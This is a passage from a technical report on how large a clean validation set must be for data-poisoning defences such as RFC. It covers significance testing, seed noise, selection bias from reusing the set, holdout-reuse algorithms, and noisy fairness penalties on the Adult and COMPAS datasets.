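| 1 point | 3,100 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 780 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3.4 points | 260 | 670 | 1,350 |

McNemar's test (1947) checks whether the difference between the two disagreement counts is significant. It squares the difference and divides by the sum of the counts. In the example, this gives (25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5. This is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the team cannot yet conclude that B is better. With 3,100 examples and the same proportions, the result would be about 7.7, which is significant.

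The 3.84 threshold is an approximation that needs at least 25 disagreements, according to *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017). A 4% disagreement rate on 300 examples would give only about 12, so the team should use the exact version of the test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss.

Many calculators written for separate test sets report the number of examples needed per model. Kotawala shows that, for close comparisons, correcting this number for pairing by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models' answers gives about half the correct number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, three of five common formulas and tools lead to 515 examples, while the correct number is 1,028.

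Pairing also rescues the guarantee for eight candidates. Bernstein's inequality resembles Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account. Suppose the best candidate's model disagrees with each of its seven rivals on at most a share *d* of examples. The probability that a rival worse by *t* or more wins is then at most

$$7\exp\left(-\frac{n\,t^2}{2(d+t/3)}\right)$$

For *d* = 4% and *t* = two points, about 1,150 examples reduce this to 5%. Hoeffding's inequality required 28,800 for the same guarantee.

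When there are only two possible labels, a team can estimate the disagreement rate before labelling anything. It runs both models on unlabelled inputs and counts how often their predictions differ, since exactly one model is right each time they do. Only the inputs on which they differ need labels to compare the two models. With 4% disagreement on 3,100 inputs, the team would label about 124. This could save a lot of work where an expert must label each input, as with malware, though the inputs themselves must still be trustworthy.

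### Does a choice need to be significant?

If the team must choose either A or B, it may not need a statistically significant difference. With 300 examples, 4% disagreement and a true gain of one point, McNemar's test would detect the difference only about one time in seven. Yet the better removal would get the higher score about four times in five, and a wrong choice would lower accuracy by only one point.

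Deciding whether to delete anything, by contrast, calls for a significance test. A removal with no true effect raises the score almost half the time, so a team that accepts every increase will keep throwing away good data. The test should be stricter when there are several candidates. A round on Adult has eight, and dividing the 5% significance level by eight raises the requirement from 3,100 examples to about 5,100.

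Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that a significant result from a small set also tends to exaggerate the gain. Under the exact test, if two models disagree on five examples and model B is right on all five, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided 6% of the time. With six examples, the figure is 3%. Model B must therefore gain at least six answers to be significantly better, and six out of 300 is two percentage points. If the true gain is one point, any significant gain measured on this set is at least double the true gain.

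### What this means for RFC

In the F-Attack results tabulated earlier, RFC raised test accuracy on Adult by 3.4 points at 10% poisoning. Detecting that gain takes 260 to 1,350 examples, depending on the disagreement rate. The low end is unlikely, since it would mean RFC's model corrected many of the undefended model's errors and made almost no new ones. About 1,000 examples seems a reasonable requirement.

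However, the 3.4-point gain comes from the whole procedure, and the validation set has to guide every round. If three rounds contributed equally, each would add about 1.1 points, and confirming one of those gains at 4% disagreement would take about 2,400 examples. RFC can use fewer because it can rank its candidates without confirming a gain. It needs to avoid harmful removals, but confusing two of nearly equal value makes little difference. Against strong attacks, the best candidate may also be much better than the rest. At 15% poisoning, RFC's total gain was 11.4 points, which even a few hundred examples would be enough to detect. The validation set helps least when the attack is mild or absent, because every candidate then has an effect close to zero and the ranking is mostly chance.

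### Removing one example or a few

Most removals of a single example change too few answers to meet the minimum of six. The attack messages that RONI caught changed enough, but a typical example among 50,000 does not. If removing it corrected one answer in 5,000 and spoiled none, the team would need 30,000 validation examples just to expect six changes.

A larger validation set would not fully solve this, because the rankings also depend on random choices made during training. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, valued 20 pictures from CIFAR-10, five of them mislabelled, by retraining a neural network and measuring its accuracy on held-out data. They repeated the calculation five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes those choices. The average correlation between the rankings was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Data Shapley, where 1 would mean perfect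 agreement. The values of the mislabelled pictures overlapped heavily with those of the correctly labelled ones.

### Retraining adds noise of its own

Training a neural network usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. One may be better than the other by luck, and a validation set of any size would faithfully report the difference. If τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds, and the team trains *r* models for each of two candidates and averages their scores, the variance of the measured gain is roughly

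$$\frac{d-g^2}{n}+\frac{2\tau^2}{r}$$

More validation examples shrink only the first term. Suppose τ is half a point and the team wants to detect a gain of one point with 80% power. One training run per candidate is then too few, even with unlimited clean data. The team needs at least four runs per candidate, and with ten it would still need up to about 5,200 validation examples. Ten runs each for eight candidates and the current training set add up to 90 training runs, where RFC would do 8. RFC probably has little of this problem, because Xu and colleagues use linear classifiers, whose training usually reaches nearly the same solution each time.

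*Phantom Gains* (2026) shows that a single run can mislead. It tested a method that trains a language model on its own majority-vote answers, using three seeds and the same 175 problems. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. With the other two, it lost more than it gained (19 gained and 29 lost in one run, 18 gained and 24 lost in the other). The first run alone would suggest that the method helped, but its result, like the other two, is not significant by McNemar's test.

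Whether seed luck counts as noise depends on what the team wants to know. If it will deploy the model it scored, a lucky model really is better. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated evaluation noise from real differences between agents trained to solve grid puzzles. Noisy evaluation accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for one type of network and 37% for another. But a cleaning defence uses the score to judge the removal, and it usually retrains afterwards, which keeps the deletion but not the luck of that run.

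Averaging over seeds reduces the noise from random variation in training, but each run has to repeat the whole training process. If all the runs continue from one partly trained model, they share the random effects of its training, and averaging doesn't remove them. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) makes this argument about methods that make a trained model forget chosen examples, and recommends varying the seeds of both the original training and the forgetting step.

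Wang and Jia propose averaging over training sets instead. Their measure, the Banzhaf value, differs from Data Shapley in giving every subset of the other examples equal weight. The method compares the average score of the models trained with an example to that of the models trained without it, so each trained model can be used in the estimate for every example. This makes better use of each training run, but many runs are still needed. Among a broad family of measures that includes leave-one-out and Data Shapley, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in the scores before two clearly different examples can swap places in the ranking.

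### Smoother scores

Accuracy does not measure how close an answer was. If a removal raises the model's probability for the correct label from 0.30 to 0.45 on a two-class problem, the answer is still wrong and accuracy does not change. *Log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, would improve. A removal that helps slightly on hundreds of examples may correct only two or three answers, so a smoother score such as log loss can detect the benefit with far less data.

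There is some theory behind this. Seldin notes that among scores between 0 and 1 with a given average, those that take only the values 0 and 1 have the largest variance. Squared error can require even fewer examples. *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) proves that if the candidate with the lowest squared error on *m* validation examples is chosen from *M* fixed candidates, its expected error is at most twice the best candidate's error plus a term proportional to log(*eM*)/*m*. Halving that term takes twice as many examples, whereas halving ε in Hoeffding's bound takes four times as many. However, the guarantee is strong only if the best candidate is already close to perfect, because the bound doubles that candidate's error.

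The main risk of log loss is that it has no upper limit. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2 on that example, which adds 0.03 to the average over 300 examples. One confident mistake can outweigh small improvements on all the others, and a single wrong validation label can have the same effect. Hoeffding's inequality also does not apply to unbounded scores. Capping the loss helps with both problems.

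A smoother score such as log loss may also favour the less accurate model. Suppose one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every example of a two-class problem. It is always right, and its log loss is 0.51. Another model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on nine examples in ten and 0.4 on the tenth. It is wrong 10% of the time, but its log loss is only 0.10. A team that cares about accuracy should use log loss to shortlist removals and accuracy to choose among them.

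Averaging each example's correctness over several models gives a smoother score that still measures accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs of a language model on 500 programming tasks. Averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5, with no extra training. This does not remove variation due to the seed, because saved versions from one run share that run's seed, but it is an easy improvement for a team with few clean labels.

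## How does repeated selection over-fit the validation set?

When a team keeps the candidate removal with the highest validation score, that score is usually partly due to luck, so it overstates how good the removal is. On 500 validation examples, this selection bias is often only a point or two for one choice, but it can grow much larger when a defence selects many times on the same examples.

Suppose every candidate removal leads to a model that is truly 80% accurate. With 500 validation examples, each model's measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 8 scores is on average 1.42 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, above the true accuracy. The highest of 80 is on average 2.43 standard errors, or about 4.3 points, above it.

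However, models trained on almost the same data tend to get the same validation examples right and wrong, so only the examples on which they disagree affect which model scores higher. If any two of the models disagree on a fraction *d* of the examples, the standard error in this calculation shrinks from 1.8 points to $\sqrt{d/2n}$, which is 0.63 points when *d* is 4%.

| Candidates | Bias, independent errors | Bias, 10% disagreement | Bias, 4% disagreement |
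|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 80 | 4.3 points | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |

An inflated score can lead to a worse choice when one useful removal competes with many useless ones, but not when all the candidates are equally good. With 4% disagreement, a removal that truly gains one point outscores seven useless candidates about 58% of the time, but outscores 79 only about 22% of the time. Proposing more candidates can therefore make cleaning worse, unless some of the extra ones are better than those already on the list.

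### Later rounds build on earlier luck

RFC deletes the selected group and repeats the process on the remaining data. Every model in the next round is trained without that group, so its validation score keeps much of the chance gain from the previous round. If none of the removals helped and the chance gains were independent across rounds, ten rounds at 0.9 points each could inflate the score by 9 points. Real models would probably gain less, because their predictions would flip back and forth on the same borderline examples.

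*Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter, describes the same fault in a common method for choosing input variables, which repeatedly drops the least useful variable and retrains the model. The method uses the same data to guide the search and to measure the model's performance, so the measurement is biased.

An attack on competition leaderboards shows how severe this over-fitting can be. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who must guess hidden yes-or-no labels and sees a score after each submission. The contestant submits lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. With 500 hidden labels and 500 submissions, the vote would score about 71% on those labels and 50% on any others. The best single list would score only about 57% on the hidden labels. Picking the best of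 *k* fixed candidates on *n* labels inflates the score by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, while the inflation from this attack grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. No cleaning defence is designed to do this, but greedy removal also keeps whatever scored well and combines it.

The guarantee for a fixed list no longer applies to RFC because its later candidates depend on earlier scores. We can repair it by counting every model that the defence could have trained, whatever the scores. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) express this count in terms of information. If *k* bits can describe everything the earlier steps revealed, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, and the union bound can cover them all.

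Each round of RFC reveals only which of 8 candidates won, but ten rounds still allow about a billion sequences of choices. Many of these lead to the same training set, because the candidates in one subgroup do not depend on what RFC has removed from another. About 470,000 distinct training sets remain. Estimating all their scores to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,350 validation examples, compared with 1,600 for a fixed list of 80 candidates. With 500 examples, the scores are guaranteed only to within 13 points for RFC and 9 for the fixed list. The number of possible sequences is far larger if an analyst watches the scores and adjusts the method by hand.

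RFC also uses the same score to tune its fairness settings, which adds to the over-fitting. Xu and colleagues describe only one separate clean validation set, so the same examples probably serve both purposes. If they tried ten settings for each candidate, a single round on Adult would involve 80 scores. This does not inflate the test results they report, as long as the test set played no part in the choices. But selecting candidates that scored well by luck could explain some of the accuracy that RFC loses on clean data, where every removal is a mistake.

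### Tuning many numbers on a few examples

The more freely a method can be adjusted to raise its validation score, the more of that score can be due to luck. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) tested this with a classifier that predicts from an input's similarity to each training example. One version had a single setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the other had a separate setting for each input feature. The second version can reproduce the first by using the same setting for every feature, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse.

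They tuned both versions on 13 datasets to minimize the selection error, which is the squared error when the model predicts each training example after learning from all the others. The flexible version had a lower selection error on 11 datasets but a higher test error rate on 10. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples, its selection error was 13% lower, but its test error rate was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the other version. In another experiment, with 64 examples, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps of tuning and then rose, while the selection error kept falling.

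A defence that learns a weight for every training example has far more to adjust. With 50,000 weights and 300 clean examples, it could find weights that suit the peculiarities of those 300. But the weights affect the fit only through the model they train, and that model cannot fit the clean examples more closely than one trained directly on them. A linear classifier with Adult's 20 features has 21 parameters, which leaves limited room for over-fitting to 300 examples. A large neural network can often fit all 300 perfectly. Meta-Weight-Net has less freedom than a defence with one weight per example, but its few hundred parameters are still as many as there are clean examples.

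Berti-Equille (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models*, which used an automated search to find good sequences of cleaning steps, such as filling in missing values and removing outliers. The model was TabPFN v2, pretrained on synthetic tables. Each of the ten datasets was missing at least 15% of its values. The study set aside 20% of the rows for validation, only 31 rows in the smallest dataset, and another 20% for testing.

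Averaged over eight random splits, two versions of the search reached test accuracies of 0.843 and 0.842, compared with 0.841 for doing nothing. According to one passage, these searches made their choices using the test set, which contradicts the results table, but the gain is negligible either way. Berti-Equille also let the search tune the details of each step, which raised the number of possible sequences from 112 to 834. The best selection score improved on nine datasets, by 0.0007 on average, but test accuracy did not improve, changing by −0.0002.

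These results are weaker evidence about removing poisoned examples. TabPFN v2 handles missing values itself, which left little for cleaning to improve, and the searches chose among standard steps instead of fitting thousands of weights. The results still show that an elaborate search guided by a validation score can do no better than leaving the data alone.

### Two algorithms for reusing a validation set

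Computer scientists have designed methods for reusing held-out data, with guarantees that hold even when each question depends on earlier answers. These methods limit what the person asking can learn about the held-out set.

Dwork and colleagues call their main algorithm Thresholdout. It needs a threshold *T*, such as 0.01, a noise level σ and a budget *B*, and it handles each proposed model as follows:

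1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than *T* plus some random noise, report the training accuracy. This reveals only that the two were close.
3. Otherwise, report the held-out accuracy with fresh noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The guarantee is that for any one model, the held-out accuracy misses the true accuracy by τ or more with probability at most β, provided that

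$$n \ge \max\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma\tau},\ \frac{\ln(6/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

This condition does not include the number of models, so someone whose models rarely over-fit the training data can check a very large number of them.

This does not help much with a few hundred examples. For an error of 5 points, β of 5%, a budget of ten and σ of 0.01, the formula requires 40,000 examples. With 500 examples, the team could have an error of 10 points and a budget of one, but σ would have to be 0.04. The noise would then have a standard deviation of at least 23 points in each comparison and 5.7 points in the one reported accuracy.

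Thresholdout is also a poor fit for data cleaning because poisoning can make training accuracy differ from clean accuracy even without over-fitting. Each such difference uses up some of the budget. The team could replace the training set in step 1 with a second clean set, but that would require more clean data.

The Ladder is simpler. Blum and Hardt designed it for competition leaderboards, and it takes only a step size η:

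1. Remember the best score released so far.
2. If a new model beats that score by more than η, release its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and remember it.
3. Otherwise, release the old score again.

Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the released score can rise at most about 1/η times. That keeps the number of possible histories small. After *t* models, the probability that the released score differs from the best true accuracy so far by more than ε + η is at most

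$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n+\left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta}+1\right)$$

For 80 models and 500 examples, even the best choice of η guarantees only that the error is at most 41 points, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 points takes about 280,000 examples. Counting RFC's possible training sets gave a much better figure because it used the details of RFC, while the Ladder's guarantee covers any strategy. The Ladder's guarantee also assumes a single participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so analysts who share a validation set should not each have a separate Ladder.

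The Ladder can work well even when the validation set is far too small for its guarantee to be useful. Blum and Hardt give a practical version that sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best, measured on the same examples. Under the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon showed a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's score was off by no more than expected from the best of the random submissions. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, though contestants had done little over-fitting there.

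### Why reused benchmarks have held up

That competition was typical. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants in these competitions repeatedly see their scores on one held-out set, and a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the rankings on the two sets and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

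Mania and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, cite replication studies in which popular benchmarks still tracked real progress after years of reuse. They attribute this to competing models making similar predictions. They show that models built for the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark agree far more than expected, and they prove that such similarity reduces over-fitting. Blum and Hardt also suggest an explanation, which is that people who use a held-out set only to check whether their latest model scores well above their previous best are in effect running the Ladder.

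The argument from similarity also applies to data cleaning, probably more strongly, because two models whose training sets differ by a few hundred examples out of 50,000 should agree more often than models from two rival contestants.

The reassurance about size does not apply to a validation set of 500 examples. The photo-quality leaderboard used 3,600 examples, and selection bias shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the bias on 500 is 2.7 times what it would be on 3,600 and 4.5 times what it would be on 10,000. With 10,000 examples and 10% disagreement, the winner of 80 equally good models would look only half a point better than it is, which a study of rankings could easily miss. With 500 examples, it would look 2.4 points better, which is more than many removals could truly gain. Contestants also have reasons to expect each new model to be an improvement, whereas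 most of RFC's candidates come from subgroups that the attacker may never have touched.

### Remedies and what they cost

An untouched final test set gives an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen model works, but it does not improve the choice, and it leaves fewer clean examples for validation. If a team with 300 trusted images sets aside 100 for testing, random error in its validation scores grows by 22%. If the cleaned and uncleaned models disagree on 4% of inputs, only about four of the 100 test images will separate them, fewer than the six needed for a significant difference. The test set also works only once, because if the team tries other removals after a disappointing result, the test set becomes a second validation set.

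Nested splits use the clean examples more efficiently. The team could divide its 300 images into five parts and run the whole defence five times. Each run would select removals on four parts (240 images) and test the final model on the fifth, so every image would be used for testing once. For ten rounds of RFC on Adult, this means 400 retrainings, plus another 80 for a final run that uses all the clean examples for selection. The five test results together estimate how well the procedure works on average, but the model from the final run may be better or worse.

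Every step that uses scores must happen inside each run. Cawley and Talbot compared tuning inside each run with tuning once on all the data and then estimating the error by repeated splits. Tuning once gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets. The difference was 1.2 points on a breast-cancer dataset, even though they tuned only two settings.

Adding the "remove nothing" candidate that RFC lacks requires no clean data and almost no computation, because the team can reuse the model selected in the previous round. Berti-Equille always kept such an option in the search. However, it gives little protection against choosing a removal that scored well by luck. If eight removals have no true effect, the chance that at least one scores higher than the current training set is eight in nine, ignoring ties.

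Requiring a minimum improvement deals with this. The practical Ladder's margin of one standard error would be about 0.9 points for 500 examples and 4% disagreement. That is too lenient for a round of eight candidate removals, since at least one would pass about half the time even if all eight were useless. To keep that chance below 5%, the team needs a margin of about 2.2 points, or 11 answers out of 500. A removal that truly gains one point would then pass only about one time in twelve. If a cluster of planted examples lowers the model's score by five points, a candidate removal that captures most of the cluster would almost always pass. To keep the same protection and still detect gains of one point reliably, the team would need thousands of clean examples.

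Even a strict margin limits the risk in only one round at a time, so ten rounds with a 5% risk each could carry a combined risk of about 40%. The team could use fresh clean examples in every round, which would make each round a fixed list again. But 500 examples spread over ten rounds leave only 50 per round, and two similar models would disagree on about two of those. With so few examples, it is better to set a low limit on the number of rounds before looking at any scores, and to stop at the first round in which no removal clears the margin.

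## Why does a fairness penalty need more clean data than accuracy?

Accuracy uses every example in the validation set, but a fairness gap compares rates that may each depend on a few dozen people. Noise in those rates also tends to raise the penalty, because the penalty cannot fall below zero. On a validation set of 1,000 examples, this noise can penalize a perfectly fair model by more than RFC gained in accuracy.

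### Which examples a fairness measure uses

Xu and colleagues test two definitions of fairness. *Equal true positive rates*, also called equal opportunity, means that the model finds the same share of the truly positive cases in every group. *Equal positive rates*, also called demographic or statistical parity, means that the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of every group, whatever the true labels are. For a group *j*, with true label *y*, prediction ŷ and group membership *z*, the two rates are

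$$\text{TPR}_j = P(\hat y = 1 \mid y = 1,\ z = j), \qquad \text{PR}_j = P(\hat y = 1 \mid z = j)$$

Suppose a validation set of 1,000 people has a smaller group of 200, of whom 50 are truly positive, and a larger group of 800, of whom 300 are truly positive. The smaller group's positive rate is calculated from all 200 members, but its true positive rate is calculated from only the 50 who are truly positive.

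Equal positive rates are also easier to check, because calculating them requires no labels. A team could measure them on thousands of unlabelled people if it trusts the inputs. But this definition of fairness conflicts with accuracy when the share of positives really differs between groups. Here 25% of the smaller group and 37.5% of the larger group are positive, so a model that made no mistakes would have a gap of 12.5 points.

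### A perfectly fair model on 1,000 examples

Suppose a model finds 60% of the positives in both groups, so its true positive rates are exactly equal. The measured rate has a standard error of 6.9 points in the smaller group and 2.8 points in the larger one. The variances add, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{300}} \approx 0.075$$

or 7.5 points. The accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 1.3 points on the same 1,000 people. Measuring the gap that precisely would take 35 times as many.

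RFC's tolerance on Adult is τ = 0.05, which is only two thirds of the gap's standard error. The measured gap therefore exceeds the tolerance about half the time, even though the true gap is zero. If σ is the standard error and the noise is roughly normal, the average penalty is

$$2\lambda\left[\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right) - \tau\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)\right)\right]$$

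where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. With λ = 3, this comes to 0.068. The fair model loses 6.8 points on average, twice the 3.4 points of accuracy that RFC gained against F-Attack at 10% poisoning. When there is a penalty at all, it averages about 13 points.

This calculation counts the gap between the two groups once, which matches the fairness target that Xu and colleagues set for Adult. Their formula for the validation score adds up each group's distance from the overall rate. That gives a slightly smaller penalty here, because the overall rate moves partway with the smaller group's rate. With their formula, the fair model receives a penalty 44% of the time and loses 4.8 points on average.

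### Why noise raises the penalty

Errors in accuracy cancel out on average because a score is as likely to be too high as too low, but errors in the penalty do not. A fair model loses 21 points of score if chance pushes its measured gap to 12 points, but it gains nothing if chance leaves the gap at 1 point. The table shows the effect for several true gaps, with the standard error held at 7.5 points.

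| True gap (points) | Penalty without noise (points) | Average penalty with noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 15 | 18.6 |
| 20 | 45 | 45.2 |

The bias is largest for a model at the tolerance and almost disappears for a very unfair one. Noise therefore also shrinks the average difference between fair and moderately unfair models. The penalty for a true gap of 10 points should be 15 points higher than for no gap, but on average it is 12 points higher.

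Common summaries of unfairness have this problem even without a tolerance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined measures such as the largest distance of any group from the average, and showed that they overstate the true differences between groups. The reason is that a distance cannot be negative, so errors in either direction tend to increase it. For the variance between *K* groups, they derive the exact amount:

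$$E[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group *k*'s rate. The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the last term. In the example, a measured gap of 10 points corresponds to a variance of 0.0050, of which noise contributes 0.0028 on average. The remaining 0.0022 corresponds to a gap of 6.6 points.

An interval around an uncorrected measure does not solve the problem, because it surrounds a number that is already too high. Such intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the data. Resampling adds its own noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second correction. On the Adult dataset, where some combinations of race and sex contain fewer than 50 people, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but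 the corrected one did not.

### The effect of λ, τ and the number of groups

Changing λ scales the penalty for real and spurious gaps by the same factor. With λ = 1, the fair model loses 2.3 points instead of 6.8, but a model with a true gap of 20 points loses only about 15. A lower λ is still sensible when the gap is poorly measured, because it gives accuracy more influence on the choice.

The tolerance has a stronger effect. The fair model loses 18 points on average with no tolerance, 1.9 points with a tolerance of 10 points and 0.4 with a tolerance of 15. However, real gaps up to the tolerance also go unpenalized. Xu and colleagues allow a gap of 20 points when they test equal positive rates on Adult. If the model in the example gave 40% of each group a positive prediction, the standard error of that gap would be 3.9 points, so noise would almost never trigger the penalty.

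Adding groups increases the penalty that a fair model receives by chance, because the score sums the penalties for all groups. Suppose there are four small groups with 50 positives each, and the overall rate is known almost exactly. A model that is fair to all four would still exceed a 5-point tolerance in at least one group 92% of the time, and would lose 23 points on average.

### How many positives does each group need?

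A reasonable requirement is that a fair model should exceed the tolerance at most 5% of the time. The tolerance must then be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the larger group has *r* times as many positives as the smaller one, and both have a true positive rate of *p*, the smaller group needs

$$n_{\text{small}} \ge \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)\,(1+1/r)}{\tau^2}$$

positives. With *p* = 0.6 and the example's ratio of six to one, this gives:

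| Tolerance | Positives in the smaller group | Size of the whole validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 2,200 |
| 5 points | 430 | 8,600 |
| 2 points | 2,700 | 54,000 |

The larger group also needs enough positives. With only 300, its standard error is 2.8 points, which is too high for a 5-point tolerance no matter how many positives the smaller group has.

### Removals that look fair on a few people

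Because the models that RFC compares are so similar, part of the penalty's bias lowers all their scores by the same amount and does little harm. But the penalty gives very unequal weight to the answers on which the models differ. One more correct answer among the smaller group's 50 positives raises accuracy by 0.1 points. If the group's measured rate is lower than the other group's and the gap is over the tolerance, the same answer also cuts the penalty by 6 points, so it counts as much as about 60 correct answers elsewhere.

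Suppose two models disagree on 4% of the examples in each group. The standard error of the difference between their fairness gaps is 3.1 points, or 9.2 points of score after multiplying by λ. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.6 points. If one removal truly gains a point of accuracy and leaves fairness unchanged, it scores higher on accuracy about 94% of the time. When both models are well over the tolerance, it scores higher on the full score only about 54% of the time.

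RFC can also reward a removal that makes the model worse. Suppose the fair model happens to find only 25 of the 50 positives in the smaller group and 180 of the 300 in the larger one. The measured gap is 10 points and the penalty is 15. If a removal then causes the model to miss another 15 positives in the larger group, accuracy falls by 1.5 points, but the measured gap drops to 5 points and the penalty disappears, so the score rises by 13.5. RFC would prefer this removal even though the original gap arose by chance and the removal creates a real one.

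Selection bias makes this more likely as the number of candidates grows. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) proves that if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule has perfect accuracy on one dataset and zero disparity on another. Such a rule can memorise the answers it needs, so a sufficiently flexible search can produce perfect scores that don't show how the rule would perform on new data. RFC is much less able to memorise in this way because it uses linear classifiers and a short list of candidates.

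A lower measured gap can also be real. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, study companies that retrain a model many times and keep the version with the smallest difference in selection rates between groups. They note that equally accurate models can differ substantially in this gap, even when trained by the same procedure. Their method gives an upper limit on how much another retraining is likely to help, allowing for the difference between the chosen model's measured and true disparity. On credit and housing data, each additional model after about 60 brought gains of only hundredths of a percent. The guarantee requires independent models from a procedure fixed in advance, so it does not cover RFC's later rounds.

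Noise matters less when an attack seriously damages fairness. In the version of F-Attack that assigned the planted examples to men, the undefended model had a gap of 19.6 points on Adult. With a standard error of 7.5 points, the measured gap would exceed the tolerance about 97% of the time. The penalty would be large enough to guide the first removals well, but it would become less reliable as the gap closed.

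### COMPAS and its third group

Xu and colleagues note that the Hispanic group of defendants in COMPAS is much smaller than the other two, but give no counts. Responsibly's *Demo*, a walkthrough of an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, gives the figures after ProPublica's filtering. The last column shows what to expect in a random validation set of 300 people from these three groups, with reoffending as the positive label.

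| Group | People | Reoffended within two years | Positives in a set of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | 1,661 | 86 |
| Caucasian | 2,103 | 822 | 43 |
| Hispanic | 509 | 189 | 10 |

The 189 Hispanic positives have to be split among training, validation and testing. If a fifth of them went to validation, that set would have 38. A fair model with a true positive rate of 60% would then exceed the 15-point tolerance for this group about 5% of the time and lose 0.4 points on average. With a validation set of 300, the group would have only ten positives, and the same model would exceed the tolerance about 31% of the time and lose 7.4 points on average.

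So the looser tolerance on COMPAS protects a perfectly fair model reasonably well if the validation set has at least a thousand people, but the models in these experiments were not perfectly fair. In all 15 of the main COMPAS experiments, RFC's final model had a measured gap of 13.4 to 16.6 points on the test data. That is close to the tolerance, where noise inflates the penalty most. If the Hispanic group had a true gap of 15 points, even 38 positives would give an average penalty of about 9 points when the correct penalty is zero. Xu and colleagues do not report which group was furthest from the overall rate, so the problem may have been smaller.

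The true number of usable positives is even lower. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica kept defendants it had followed for less than two years only if they reoffended, so the file contained over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. If the error affected all groups equally, about 130 of the 189 Hispanic positives would remain after correction. Barenstein also found that the correction hardly changes the rate at which COMPAS scores miss reoffenders, so it mainly makes a true positive rate noisier.

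### Do fairness constraints hold on new data?

The same difficulty appears when a model has to satisfy a fairness limit during training. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of enforcing such limits. The first used all the data both to fit the model and to check the limits. The second fitted the model on one half of the data and used the other half to decide how strongly to enforce each limit. The table shows results on three of the four datasets, averaged over 100 runs. A violation is the largest amount by which any group exceeded its limit, and a negative number means every group met its limit.

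| Dataset | Violation in training, one set | Violation on test data, one set | Violation on test data, two halves | Test error, one set → two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% → 37.8% |
| Adult | 0 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% → 16.9% |
| Communities and Crime | 0 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% → 19.9% |

Models trained with one set met their fairness limits on the training data but violated them on new data. Splitting the data into separate halves mostly fixed this, but the models had less data to learn from and made more errors. On the fourth dataset, on matching business listings, splitting made almost no difference to the test violation. Cotter and colleagues deliberately used overly complex neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, so RFC's linear classifiers should overfit less. Some of the test violation may also be the upward bias that Lum and colleagues describe,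 because the violation is measured as the largest of several noisy numbers. This bias cannot explain all of the violation, because separate halves gave much smaller violations on the same test data.

Cotter and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a constraint measured on *n* validation examples can be from its true value. Up to constant factors, it is

$$B\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(1/\epsilon)+\ln(m/\delta)}{n}}$$

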